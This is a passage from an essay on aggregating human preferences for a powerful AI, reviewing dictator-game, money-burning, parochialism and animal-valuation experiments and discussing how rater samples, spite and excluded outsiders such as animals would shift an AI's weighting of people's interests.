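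Causation could also run the other way, because societies whose members already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade. Within a society, the people most involved in markets generally didn't offer more. Henrich's team can explain this by arguing that a whole group shares its norms, so even someone who rarely visits a shop learns them. But among the Tsimane, generosity varied from village to village, and villages closer to a market town were no more generous than those farther away.

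If trade does change how people treat strangers, a powerful AI that changed how people earn a living would also change the preferences it was supposed to aggregate.

### Engel's comparison

Engel's meta-analysis seems to contradict the link with markets. In the indigenous societies in his data, an equal split was the most common choice and people rarely gave nothing. A country's level of development had a strong negative relationship with giving, but this relationship was no longer significant once Engel controlled for other features of the experiments.

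Differences in who took part probably explain much of the conflict between the two comparisons. Most dictator game players in rich countries have been students, who give less than other adults, so comparing indigenous societies with the usual laboratory results partly means comparing adults with students. Henrich's team compared adults with adults, and its American participants came from rural Missouri. These differences don't explain why hardly anyone in the small societies gave nothing.

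*Social preferences across different populations* compares 144 results from dictator games in 30 countries with 96 from ultimatum games in 29. If proposers in the ultimatum game made offers purely out of fairness, they would give as much in the dictator game, where nobody can reject the offer. In rich countries, people give much less in the dictator game. The poorer the country, the less likely the analysis is to find a difference between the games, whether it measures development by income and poverty, ease of doing business, or the share of people with a bank account. The first study of small societies fits this pattern loosely. Tsimane dictators gave 86% as much as Tsimane proposers offered, compared with about 60% for students, but the figure for the Hadza was also 60%.

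An AI that ranked societies' generosity by their ultimatum offers could get the order wrong, because low offers in a poor country may still reflect considerable generosity, while high offers in a rich one may be due in large part to fear of rejection.

### The Global Preference Survey

The small-scale societies are varied but have few members. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the Global Preference Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain about 90% of the world's population. The survey measures altruism with a hypothetical donation decision and a question about willingness to give to good causes.

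It measures positive reciprocity, the willingness to repay kindness, partly by asking people to imagine that they are lost and a stranger spends about €20 taking them where they want to go but refuses payment. They have six presents with them, worth between €5 and €30, and are asked whether they would give the stranger one and, if so, which. It measures negative reciprocity with three questions about taking revenge and punishing unfair behaviour. The researchers adjusted the sums of money to each country's median income.

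None of the choices involved real money. To select the questions, Falk and colleagues had 409 German undergraduates play games for real money, and kept the questions whose answers best predicted how the students played. That only shows that the questions work for German students, but there is some evidence that they work elsewhere. In almost every country, people who score high on social preferences are also more likely to say they donate, volunteer and help strangers.

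Altruism, positive reciprocity and trust tend to go together. They are especially strong across Asia and relatively weak in sub-Saharan Africa, but they vary more within countries than between them. Women are more prosocial than men on average, and people with higher cognitive skills are more prosocial than people with lower ones.

In the games played in small societies, which society a person belonged to also accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so offers from two people in different societies typically differ by only about 7% more than offers from two people in the same one. In Henrich's second study, market integration, religion and seven other characteristics together accounted for just 10% of the variation in what individual dictators gave.

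It matters which countries an AI's raters come from, because a large random sample averages out individual differences but doesn't correct for bias in recruitment. If a developer recruits 10,000 people at random from one country, the sample will have about the right proportions of generous and selfish people for that country, but not for the world. Recruitment can also be biased within a country. Students are selfish much more often than the general population, so recruiting them could distort the result more than choosing the wrong country.

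### One set of averages, three results

Imagine three countries. Country A has 1.4 billion people, who give away 26% of their money in the dictator game on average. Country B has 300 million, who give 47%, and country C has 100 million, who give 35%. The 26% and 47% are the lowest and highest averages in Henrich's second study, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose that 80% of the people who rate AI answers live in country B and 10% live in each of the other two.

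| Weighting | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 78% | 17% | 6% | 30% |
| Equally by country | 33% | 33% | 33% | 36% |
| By supply of ratings | 10% | 80% | 10% | 44% |

The average rises by almost half from the first row to the last, even though nobody has become more generous. If A and B swap their averages, the order reverses to 43%, 36% and 29%. A developer who uses raters who are easy to recruit can't know in advance whether they will make the AI look kinder or more selfish than humanity.

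Weighting by population treats people equally, and Yudkowsky's proposal would do this by counting everyone alive. Giving each country equal weight, as the United Nations General Assembly does, stops the largest countries from deciding everything. The only argument for weighting by supply of ratings is that these are the ratings the developer has.

Researchers can weight by country without meaning to. The Global Preference Survey interviewed 2,574 people in China and 504 in Haiti. A simple average of all the answers would give Haiti more than 25 times as much influence per resident as China.

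How much the choice of sample matters for outsiders depends on the rule for combining preferences. If each person's weights add up to 1, any change in the sample's average carries over to outsiders in full. In a plain sum where people care about each stranger separately, the choice hardly matters. Doubling the weight of 0.05 in the earlier example raises an outsider's weight from 98% to 99% of a counted person's. If people instead have a fixed amount of concern, the choice matters more, and doubling that concern raises an outsider's weight from about 8% to 12.5%.

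These calculations assume that people in a more generous country are equally more generous to everyone. Players in the small societies usually divided money with someone from their own community, so the experiments provide little evidence about generosity towards outsiders. People also differ in how strongly they favour their own nation.

### Who the raters are

The raters for commercial AI systems are not a random sample of any population. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors, 19 of whom answered a demographic survey. Of those who answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, so roughly three fifths came from three countries with about 8% of the world's people. OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly because their judgments in a screening test agreed with those of its own researchers. The team is too small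 and the data too old to describe today's raters, but the example shows that a fairly international group can still be very unrepresentative of the world, and that an employer can select raters for their opinions as well as their skill.

Even a well-designed survey like the Global Preference Survey leaves people out. In the United Arab Emirates, it included only Emiratis and Arab expatriates, which excluded more than half of the adults living there. Falk and colleagues also had to leave out Tibet and Xinjiang, and they surveyed nobody under 15 in any country. An AI that relied on such data would not count the preferences of many migrant workers in the country where they live.

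Averaging also hides disagreement among the people a developer does reach. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) instead sorts what people say in survey responses about the AI systems they want. Under its instructions, a coder records whether each person wants each value on a list, doesn't want it, has mixed views or doesn't mention it, so opposing preferences are recorded separately. The coder must point to evidence in the response before choosing and may not guess at anything the person left unsaid.

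This method codes a value as 0 if the person doesn't mention it. That is sensible for describing the responses, but adding up the codes and treating the total as a goal for an AI would be risky. Someone who asks only for accurate and polite answers has expressed no view about how an AI should treat strangers. If most people answer that way, they might not care how it treats strangers, or they might take it for granted that a decent machine wouldn't harm anyone.

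Any estimate of how much weight a typical person puts on others depends on whom researchers ask, how much they count each answer and what they do about people who didn't answer. Average dictator gifts in these societies ran from about 20% to 47%, so any weighted average of them must also fall in that range. Within it, a developer could more than double measured generosity by choosing whom to recruit, without anyone lying or making a mistake.

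## People who will pay to make others worse off

In an ordinary dictator game, the worst Ann can do to Ben is give him nothing. She would do that whether she only wanted to keep her own money or would also pay to take away his, so average gifts can't be used to measure spite. Experimenters can detect spite only if they give people a way to harm others.

### Punishing people who pay in

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play public goods games in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round every player received 20 tokens, and each token paid into a shared fund returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. In one of the two versions, players then saw what the others had paid in and could punish them, giving up one token to take three from someone else. Nobody learned who had punished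 them.

Players in every city punished free riders, meaning those who had paid in less than the punisher, and the cities differed only a little in how harshly they did it. They differed much more in how they treated players who had paid in as much as the punisher or more. Punishing these players is what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, and in some cities people punished these contributors as harshly as free riders. (The measure includes players who had paid in exactly the same amount, so it overstates how often people attacked someone more generous than themselves.)

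| City | Average paid in, no punishment | Average paid in, with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When nobody could punish, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. The option to punish nearly doubled contributions in Boston and made no difference in Muscat. It raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and had no significant effect in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions (a correlation of −0.90).

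Much of this punishment was probably revenge. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next, perhaps because they guessed that high contributors had punished them. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law is weaker and people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues suggest several other motives, including resentment of do-gooders and a wish to come out ahead of the victim, who loses three tokens for every one the punisher loses. Some players may have meant well, and punished someone who had contributed as much as they did in order to push the whole group to contribute more.

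### Burning strangers' money

Other experiments leave out the shared fund, so nobody has done anything to deserve punishment. In the first of these, Zizzo and Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), people could give up some of their own cash to "burn" other players' money. According to Innovations Report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62% did so. When burning became 10% more expensive, people usually cut back by less than 10%.

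However, some players had received a bonus they had done nothing to earn, and the burners mostly targeted the rich. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) reports three related experiments in which 80% of those who burned or redistributed money acted as "rank egalitarians", targeting people who ranked higher. The players disagreed about who deserved to lose money. Those without a bonus targeted bonus money, while those with one targeted money that others had earned at least as much. This looks like envy or a self-serving sense of fairness, and it need not involve any pleasure in harm.

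Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove both motives. Forty students at Tilburg earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's earnings, which cost them nothing and gained them nothing. They destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see what they had done, and in 39.4% when random losses helped to hide it. Students who had probably earned less than their partner were no more destructive than others.

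Because destruction was free, these figures include people who felt very slight ill will or were just bored. Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann later charged for it. According to Jeon and Mago's (2026) review, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, people in this version played only once and had to pay one unit to destroy five. When they could hide what they had done, 25.8% destroyed money, compared with 10% when they couldn't. Anyone who pays one unit purely to take five from a stranger must put a weight below −0.2 on the stranger's money.

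*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combines 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People destroyed other players' money in about 30% of cases, and on average they destroyed 20% of what they could have. They did it less often when others could observe them. In the games most like those above, they also did it less often when it cost them something, and they treated members of other groups worse than members of their own.

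### How much of this is spite?

Fear explains a large part of the destruction, so it doesn't show that a third of people are sadists. Among the people who secretly destroyed money in Abbink and Herrmann's game, 56% expected their partner to do the same to them. In another game that Jeon and Mago describe, a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and make the partner unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power and zero when only one did.

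Some people still destroy money when the fear is removed. In two other experiments where the victim could not retaliate, 15.5% and about 11% of people did so. Those in the second experiment paid nothing to do it and knew nothing about the other person. So perhaps one person in ten will harm a stranger just because they want to, at least when it is free, though one experiment found nobody who would.

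Some people harm others to enforce a norm. During the pandemic, people in Japan paid to reduce donations to businesses that had stayed open against the government's request, but stopped when they learned that a business had taken safety measures or was close to bankruptcy. Students in Boston punished free riders, which nearly doubled what their groups paid in. An AI that treated every payment to harm someone as spite would misread the motives of both groups.

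Spite also seems to depend heavily on the setting. In one experiment, 22% of people who had not hugged anyone beforehand destroyed money, while nobody did after a hug. In another, adolescents in eastern Slovakia who saw their peers act destructively were more than twice as likely to copy them when the victim was Roma as when the victim belonged to their own ethnic group. When the peers were peaceful, the discrimination almost disappeared. This is encouraging about most people's character, but it means hostility towards a minority can spread quickly through a population that showed little of it before.

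### Spite in the sum

Take the plain sum over 1,000 counted people again, but suppose that a share p of them are spiteful and put −0.3 on each other person, while the rest still put 0.05. A typical person's total weight is then

1 + 999 × [0.05(1 − p) − 0.3p]

With no spiteful people, this is 50.95. If 10% are spiteful it falls to 16, and above about 14.6% it turns negative. The AI would then give up something of value to make people worse off. It would do this to everyone, including the spiteful, because each of them is also a stranger to everyone else.

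The more strongly spiteful people feel, the fewer of them it takes to make the total negative. In a large population, this happens when their share p exceeds a/(a + s), where kind people put weight a on a stranger and spiteful people put weight −s. If s is 5 instead of 0.3, 1% of the population is enough.

The measured weights suggest that poor strangers are fairly safe, since most people put a clearly positive weight on them, but rich strangers may not be. In Bruhin's Zurich data, 10% of students disliked being behind, and the average weight on a richer stranger would have turned negative if that share had been about 29%. But in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, the average is about −0.3. If people applied that weight to each richer person separately, the weights on the richest of 1,000 people, including their own weight of 1 on themselves, would add up to 1 − 999 × 0.3, or about −299,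 and the AI would destroy their money.

Spite is nearly harmless, however, if each person has a fixed amount of it spread over everyone else. Someone who spreads a total of −0.3 over 999 people takes only 0.0003 from each person's weight. Even if everybody did this, each person would still have a weight of 0.7.

Spite becomes dangerous when people direct it at a particular group. Suppose the AI counts a million people, most of whom spread a total concern of 0.3 over everyone else. A minority of 1,000 has enemies who each spread a total of −0.3 over its members. Each member starts with a weight of about 1.3, made up of 1 from themselves and 0.3 from the kind majority, and loses 0.0003 for every enemy. About 4,330 enemies, or 0.43% of the population, are enough to make that weight negative. That is a little over four enemies per victim, so five people who all hate the same neighbour could turn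 the AI against that person. Small groups are therefore the easiest to turn the AI against.

Outsiders are in a worse position because their own preferences don't give them a weight of 1. If the million counted people each spread a total weight of 0.1 over a million outsiders, every outsider gets 0.1. About 330 enemies would then be enough to give a group of 1,000 outsiders a negative weight.

### Cederborg's argument

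Thomas Cederborg thinks the danger goes beyond any particular formula. He starts with the version of CEV whose flaw Yudkowsky later conceded, in which people's representatives bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome if they failed to agree. In Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), a tiny number of fanatics want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. Their representatives will vote for the maximum punishment unless the heretics' representatives agree to a lesser one. The heretics agree because they prefer the certainty of a lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum. The lesser punishment can be almost unimaginably bad, as long as a clever enough AI can think of something much worse.

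One reader of the post suggests a smaller version with five people, cake and spanking. Four people want everyone to have cake, the fifth wants to spank the other four, and the lottery gives each person's wish a one in five chance. If a spanking is ten times as bad as cake is good, the lottery is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 to each of the four. Each would rather have a certain spanking, if it was mild enough to be less bad than −1.2. If the fifth person wanted something 1,000 times as bad as cake is good, the lottery would be worth −199.2 to each of the four, and each would accept nearly twenty full spankings to avoid it.

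The fanatics' threat works only because of the lottery, as Cederborg accepts. Without the lottery they would have nothing to bargain with, but any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Yudkowsky's original condition, that the AI act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree, would also stop a tiny group of fanatics, but not a large one.

The argument also assumes that the fanatics' hatred would survive learning more and thinking better. The forum post *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) doubts that it often would. It argues that rulers do many of their worst deeds to stay in power and would have no reason to continue once they were secure. It also argues that people who hate an enemy might want him to suffer, but few would want to create trillions of copies of him to torture. Several readers disagreed. One wrote that some people enjoy terrorising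 others for its own sake, and that a believer who lost faith in God might still feel that a just world includes a hell.

Nobody has run an experiment that could settle this. People who destroy 80 cents of a stranger's earnings may be horrified by torture, and the hug experiment suggests that many of them would stop with very little encouragement. But Cederborg's argument requires only a few real fanatics among billions of people. The post's optimism is also about the future as a whole. It allows that a ruler might torment a few thousand enemies for ever, and Cederborg is worried about those people.

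He claims more broadly that any AI that does what a group wants has this fault. He imagines a man called Steve in a group of billions, who has practically no influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts. This is true whether the AI combines preferences by sum, majority vote or bargain. Steve won't necessarily be harmed. In a sum, he is safe until his enemies are numerous enough or their preferences are strong enough. Steve has almost no control over his country's laws either, but democracies, unlike a simple aggregate, usually give him rights that a majority cannot easily vote away.

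### Leaving spite out of the count

The usual remedy is to ignore hostile preferences before adding up the rest. Harsanyi wanted to leave out all preferences about other people, but he had an additional reason for leaving out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering" preferences. Rights work at a later stage, by ruling out some of the outcomes that the sum might favour.

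In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats each person's utility as their own well-being plus other people's well-being multiplied by a caring factor, which is negative for a sadist. Citing Harsanyi, he cautiously suggests that designers could make an exception for sadistic preferences and have the machine ignore them. In the example with 1,000 people, if 15% are spiteful, changing their caring factor from −0.3 to 0 raises the weight on a typical person's well-being from about −1.5 to about 43. Unlike Harsanyi's broader exclusion, this still counts people's kindness towards one another and towards outsiders.

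Pride and envy are harder to deal with than sadism. Russell points out that they enter the sum in the same way, because they also make one person gain from another's loss. The money-burning experiments suggest that they are much more common. A developer would have to decide whether Zizzo's rank egalitarians acted from envy, which should be ignored, or from a desire for fairness, which should be counted. The fanatics would raise the same difficulty, since they regard punishing heretics as justice.

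Cederborg proposes that the AI take account of a preference about someone only if it counts as concern for that person's well-being or if that person approves of it. This rule handles ordinary punishment fairly well. The AI would ignore wishes to see a murderer suffer, since he would not approve of them, but it could still lock him up because other people's wish to be safe is a preference about themselves. The first condition is the weak point. An inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls believes he is acting out of concern for their well-being, so someone would have to tell the AI that he is wrong.

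Critics can therefore say that if developers have to remove cruelty from human preferences before the AI may act on them, the AI's benevolence comes from the developers' values. In *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a reader of *Human Compatible* similarly argues that if law and ethics limit what a machine learns from behaviour, behaviour can't be the ultimate source of information about what the machine should do. A defender of idealised human values more or less accepts the point in a comment on *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of the book. If cats turned out to want to torture every other species for ever, the commenter writes, nobody should give that wish equal weight, because the aim is for all beings to have good lives rather than an equal say.

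A developer can answer that counting a sadist's wishes is also a moral choice, so every way of adding up preferences reflects the developer's values. Ignoring spite also requires much less moral judgement than writing a complete ethics for the AI, and most people would probably vote for it, since nearly everyone has more to lose from other people's spite than to gain from their own. But that reason applies only to potential victims who can also vote. Cederborg's rule protects only the individuals whose preferences the AI is meant to follow, which excludes pigs. If someone enjoys hurting pigs, the AI will discount this only if the developer has extended the rule to animals or if enough other people mind.

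## Concern for foreigners, animals and AIs

Few people hate pigs, so indifference is a greater danger to most pigs than spite. In a large plain sum, the ratio b/a matters most for them, where b is people's concern for an outsider and a is their concern for a stranger in their own group. The games described so far mostly measure a, because the recipient is usually a fellow student or someone from the same community. To estimate b, experimenters have to make the recipient an outsider.

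### Foreigners

Foreigners are outsiders only if the developer leaves them out, for example by training an AI on ratings from one country.

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), 18,411 people played a prisoner's dilemma online. Each player had ten units, together worth about 25 minutes of the average local wage, and could pass any number of them to a partner, who had the same choice. Each unit passed was doubled, so someone who puts a weight above 0.5 on the partner's payoff should pass everything, whatever the partner does. Over twelve rounds, players met partners from their own nation, partners from other nations and partners of unknown nationality.

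People passed about 41% of their units on average. They passed more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference was small, averaging 0.22 standard deviations, and ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. It was about as large when choices stayed private as when players expected them to appear online under a pseudonym, so a wish to look loyal probably doesn't explain it. Most of the choices were hypothetical, but paying real money didn't change the results in the three countries where the researchers tried it.

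Even this small gap may exaggerate the difference in concern, because players expected compatriots to pass more and some may simply have been matching that generosity. Romano and colleagues found that people were favouring their own nation rather than trying to hurt others, but accept that a prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of hostility.

The gap looks larger when people have to divide money between a compatriot and a foreigner. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, report a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine dividing $1,000, adjusted for local incomes, between a random person from their own country and a random person from anywhere in the world with the same standard of living. Respondents could not keep any of it. The average share for the foreigner was 37.5%.

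We can convert this share into a weight if we assume that the value of money to a recipient grows with its logarithm, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the last. The best division is then proportional to the weights, so the average answer gives a foreigner 37.5/62.5, or 0.6, of a compatriot's weight. This figure depends heavily on the assumption, because someone who thought every extra dollar was equally valuable would give the whole $1,000 to a recipient they preferred even slightly.

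People don't seem to think this favouritism is morally wrong. The interviewers asked half the respondents what they would do if they did what was morally right. Across all the survey's questions, including those about friends, relatives and neighbours versus strangers, this wording lowered the share for the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points.

In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchene criticise an earlier American survey that used similar questions. Americans may have given compatriots more so that the money did equal good, for example because they thought $100 buys less in the United States. If so, people in poor countries should favour foreigners, but Cappelen and colleagues found almost no relationship between a country's income and how its people treat foreigners. A second criticism, which is harder to dismiss, is that people who have to imagine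 a foreigner as well off as their compatriots may hardly think of the poorest countries, so their answers may be weak evidence of how they would treat the people who most need help.

With a weight of 0.6, foreigners left out of a large plain sum would do fairly well, but including them in the sum doesn't entirely remove the effect of favouritism. Suppose everyone in a world of 8 billion puts a weight of a on each compatriot and 0.6a on each foreigner. Someone in a country of 1.4 billion people then gets a total weight of 1.4a + 0.6 × 6.6a, or 5.36a (in billions), while someone in a country of one million gets about 4.8a. The AI would value the first person's interests about 12% more, only because that person has more compatriots.

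### Ten euros or a mouse

In 2012, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. Participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas, and the experimenters kept every saved mouse alive. When people chose alone between €10 and the mouse, 46% took the money. *Markets Tempt* quotes a passage from the study reporting that 27.1% refused even €50 in a version with larger sums.

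Other participants bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. When seven buyers faced nine sellers, the figure was 76% and the average price of a mouse fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

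Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, object that almost the same share of mice died in both settings, 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% when they bargained in pairs. They also think the "market" label fits the people who decided alone better than the pairs, because a shopper deciding whether to pay more for fair-trade chocolate also faces a fixed price and seldom bargains.

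The people who chose alone had also decided only once, while the bargainers had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences. Their participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. These are the shares who were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

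| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a market | 41% | 69% |
| In a market | 42% | 75% |

Repeating the decision had a large effect, but the market had no significant effect. The figures for ten decisions use each person's lowest price. About 60% of those who decided repeatedly outside a market changed their price at least once. Judged by their lowest price, 89% of this group would give up the surgery for 10 francs or less, but judged by their highest, only 42% would, the same as among people who decided once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that one decent choice may have made people feel entitled to a selfish one. An AI that learned from years of someone's shopping would also have to decide which choices to count if the person bought free-range eggs in some weeks and the cheapest ones in others.

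About as many people chose money over a mouse's life as chose money over a leprosy patient's surgery. The currencies and procedures differed, but even if they had been the same, the result would not show that people value the mouse and the patient equally. Someone who turns down €10 to save a mouse might accept €100, but might refuse any sum if taking it denied a patient surgery. Researchers can only learn how people rank animals and humans by asking them to choose between the two.

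### Animals against people

*Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) asked 222 American adults and 207 children aged five to nine which of two sinking boats they would save. Almost all the adults chose one person over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. If they were weighing lives at all, they valued a dog's life at less than a hundredth of a person's. But 71% of the children chose 100 dogs over one person, and most chose ten pigs over one person. Wilks and colleagues infer that people probably learn from their society to put humans so far above animals. If so, adults' preferences about animals depend partly on how they were brought up, and an AI could have different preferences to follow if people were brought up differently.

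Many adults would not trade human lives for animal lives at any rate. In one experiment in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, 83.8% thought it right to kill ten pigs to save 100 humans, but only 4.2% thought it right to kill ten humans to save 100 pigs. When asked about larger numbers, 83.8% said it would never be right to kill ten humans, however many pigs it saved. Some of this is a general objection to killing people, since 46.5% also said it would never be right to kill ten humans, however many other humans it saved. The rest seem to put humans in a separate class from pigs. Taken literally, such preferences violate the axiom in Harsanyi's theorem that no outcome is infinitely better than another, so no finite weight on a pig can represent them.

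Averages also obscure large differences in how people value animals. Researchers have asked people how many animals of a given kind equal one human in moral value. *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count* reports that many people considered one animal equal to one human, many said that no number would be enough, and others gave answers in between.

Payments follow the same pattern. Lusk and Norwood (2011) measured how much people value improvements in the lives of farm animals. According to Faunalytics' *Speciesism, Altruism And The Economics Of Animal Welfare*, American adults would pay an average of $57 to improve the lives of 1,000 animals, but the average is that high only because a small minority would pay large sums.

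Valuations of $57 each can add up to a large sum, because everyone who cares about the animals benefits from the same improvement. If 1,000 people each valued an improvement for 1,000 animals at $57, an AI that added up their preferences would spend up to $57,000 of their money on it, or $57 per animal. With a million people, it would spend up to $57,000 per animal. This holds only if people value the animals' welfare itself and not the satisfaction of paying for it. A developer whose sample missed the generous minority would also get a far lower figure.

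People who are kinder to animals may also be kinder to other people. In *Animal welfare and human ethics*, participants could give up money to buy a laying hen better food, daylight and more space. Those who cared more about the hen also held higher moral standards towards humans. A developer who recruited kinder raters would therefore probably raise both a and b, but not necessarily the ratio between them.

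Learning more about animals' minds would probably not be enough to make most people value animals as much as humans. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) found in six studies with 2,217 people that most put humans before animals even when told that the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. This weakens the argument that an AI can safely leave animals out of the preferences it aggregates because people would care about them if they knew more. People might still change their minds after long reflection.

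### Sharing with machines

Whether any AI system has welfare is an open question, but experiments can measure how people treat a machine when generosity costs them money, and how much that treatment depends on who ends up with the money.

von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, recruited 1,198 Americans, three quarters of whom made decisions. They repeatedly chose between a division of money that favoured themselves and one that was better for a partner. The partner was either a person or a machine. Some of those with a machine learned that its earnings went to its programmer or to an uninvolved participant, others that the machine kept them or that nobody received them, and others learned nothing about the money.

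| Who received the partner's money | Generous choices | Approximate weight on a poorer partner |
|---|---|---|
| A human partner | 30% | 0.54 |
| An uninvolved person behind the machine | 24% | 0.32 |
| The machine's programmer | 24% | 0.33 |
| The machine | 13% | 0 |
| Nobody | 9% | 0 |
| Players were not told | 14% | 0 |

The weights come from the same formula Bruhin's team used in Zurich. People seem to have cared about the recipient of the money, and a machine has no use for money. *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams* reports a smaller gap in a dictator game, where people gave a robot just under 40% of what they gave a human.

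Von Schenk and colleagues classed 55% of players as spiteful when their partner was a machine whose earnings went to nobody, compared with 11% when the partner was human. This is weak evidence of cruelty, because nobody loses anything when such a machine's balance goes down. For the same reason, these experiments can't predict how people would treat an AI that they believed could suffer.

The uninvolved person behind the machine was as real as the human partner and received real money, yet participants gave that person only about 60% as much weight. This matters more for an AI that follows aggregated preferences, because if people come to deal with each other mainly through AI agents, their choices may show less concern for other humans.

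Players were also more likely to believe what suited them. Among those who were told nothing about the machine's earnings, 42% thought nobody received those earnings, compared with 18% of people who read the same instructions without playing. Anyone who profits from an AI system has a similar motive to conclude that it can't be harmed, and an AI that learned from its users' opinions could mistake that conclusion for evidence.

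### Caring a little and caring only when it is free

Someone who cares a little about hens will give up something small to help them, while someone who treats hens' interests as a tiebreaker will help only when the options are equally good for people. Both would say yes if a survey asked whether hens should suffer less, so to tell them apart a developer needs to ask whether they would give something up to reduce that suffering. Exact ties are rare, so an AI that used hens' interests only to break ties would almost never act on them.

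A small positive weight does much more for animals than a weight of zero. Suppose an AI gives a hen's suffering one thousandth of the weight it gives a person's. It would spare a hen 1,000 units of suffering whenever doing so harmed people by less than one unit. If two designs for an office block cost almost the same and one kills far fewer birds, a similar weight on birds would probably be enough for the AI to choose that design. A powerful AI may be able to make many improvements that require this little sacrifice from people.

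The same weight would also allow the AI to cause a hen 999 units of suffering to gain one unit for a person. People already accept trades of this kind when they buy meat, but they consider only a few options at a time. A more capable AI could help outsiders with less sacrifice from people, but by searching through millions of plans it could also find many more in which people gain slightly and outsiders lose heavily. A foreigner with a weight of 0.6 is fairly safe, because the AI would impose a loss of at most 1.7 units for each unit gained. For most adults in the sinking-boat experiment, the limit for a dog would be above 100 units. The number of animals at stake would protect them only if people's concern grew with it.

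### Counting outsiders directly

A developer could instead give outsiders their own weight in the sum, as each counted person already has. A pig suffers just as much when nobody cares about it, so anyone who thinks suffering matters in itself has a reason to count the pig's suffering directly. Lusk and Norwood describe a similar dispute in economics, where cost-benefit analysis usually counts only human well-being and some philosophers call this unjustifiable prejudice.

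Arbital expects people who reflect to look after animals, but admits that the same argument, taken alone, would let an AI's developers count only themselves and rely on their own reflection to look after everybody else. Few other people would accept that. The remaining defence is political. Humans have to agree on a target, and many might accept the simple rule of counting every living human equally. Once vegans demand votes for animals, others may demand them for gods, ancestors or forests, and the agreement could collapse. This is a serious reason for caution, but it is about who has the power to object rather than whose interests matter.

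Outsiders' preferences are also hard to find out. Nobody can ask a pig, or a person who has not been born, what they want. A developer could observe what pigs will work to get, much as Russell's machine would learn from human behaviour, but this would only show how a pig ranks its options, not how its strongest wish compares with a person's. Harsanyi's method of imagining oneself in someone else's position, with their tastes, is already hard to apply between two humans and would be harder with a pig.

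Even if we knew animals' preferences perfectly, we would not want an AI to follow some of them. Spiders, for example, presumably want to go on eating live prey. It may be better to count animals' welfare and ignore their other preferences. If AIs' preferences counted too, a company could copy a system a million times and gain a million votes for whatever it had trained the system to want.

Most people may not want outsiders to count equally. The adults who would never sacrifice ten humans for any number of pigs would surely object, and an AI that overruled them would no longer simply be doing what people want. But the people whose preferences an AI follows can't entirely decide who counts, because someone has to choose the voters before they can vote on it.

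The second test requires only that outsiders get substantial weight, not equal weight. A developer could set a minimum weight that people's own concern could add to but not reduce. Even a low minimum would have large effects. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, so a weight of 0.01 each would give them as much influence as 200 million people. The developer could also let those already counted add some animals or AIs later, if they became convinced that these deserved it. This would keep a mistaken exclusion from becoming permanent, but until they were added, those left out would depend on the goodwill of people who might lose by including them.

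These objections apply only weakly to foreigners, who can state their preferences and can't be copied. The average person also already gives a foreigner more than half the weight of a compatriot. Leaving foreigners out mainly saves a developer the cost of surveying them.

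## Deciding by majority vote or pairwise comparison

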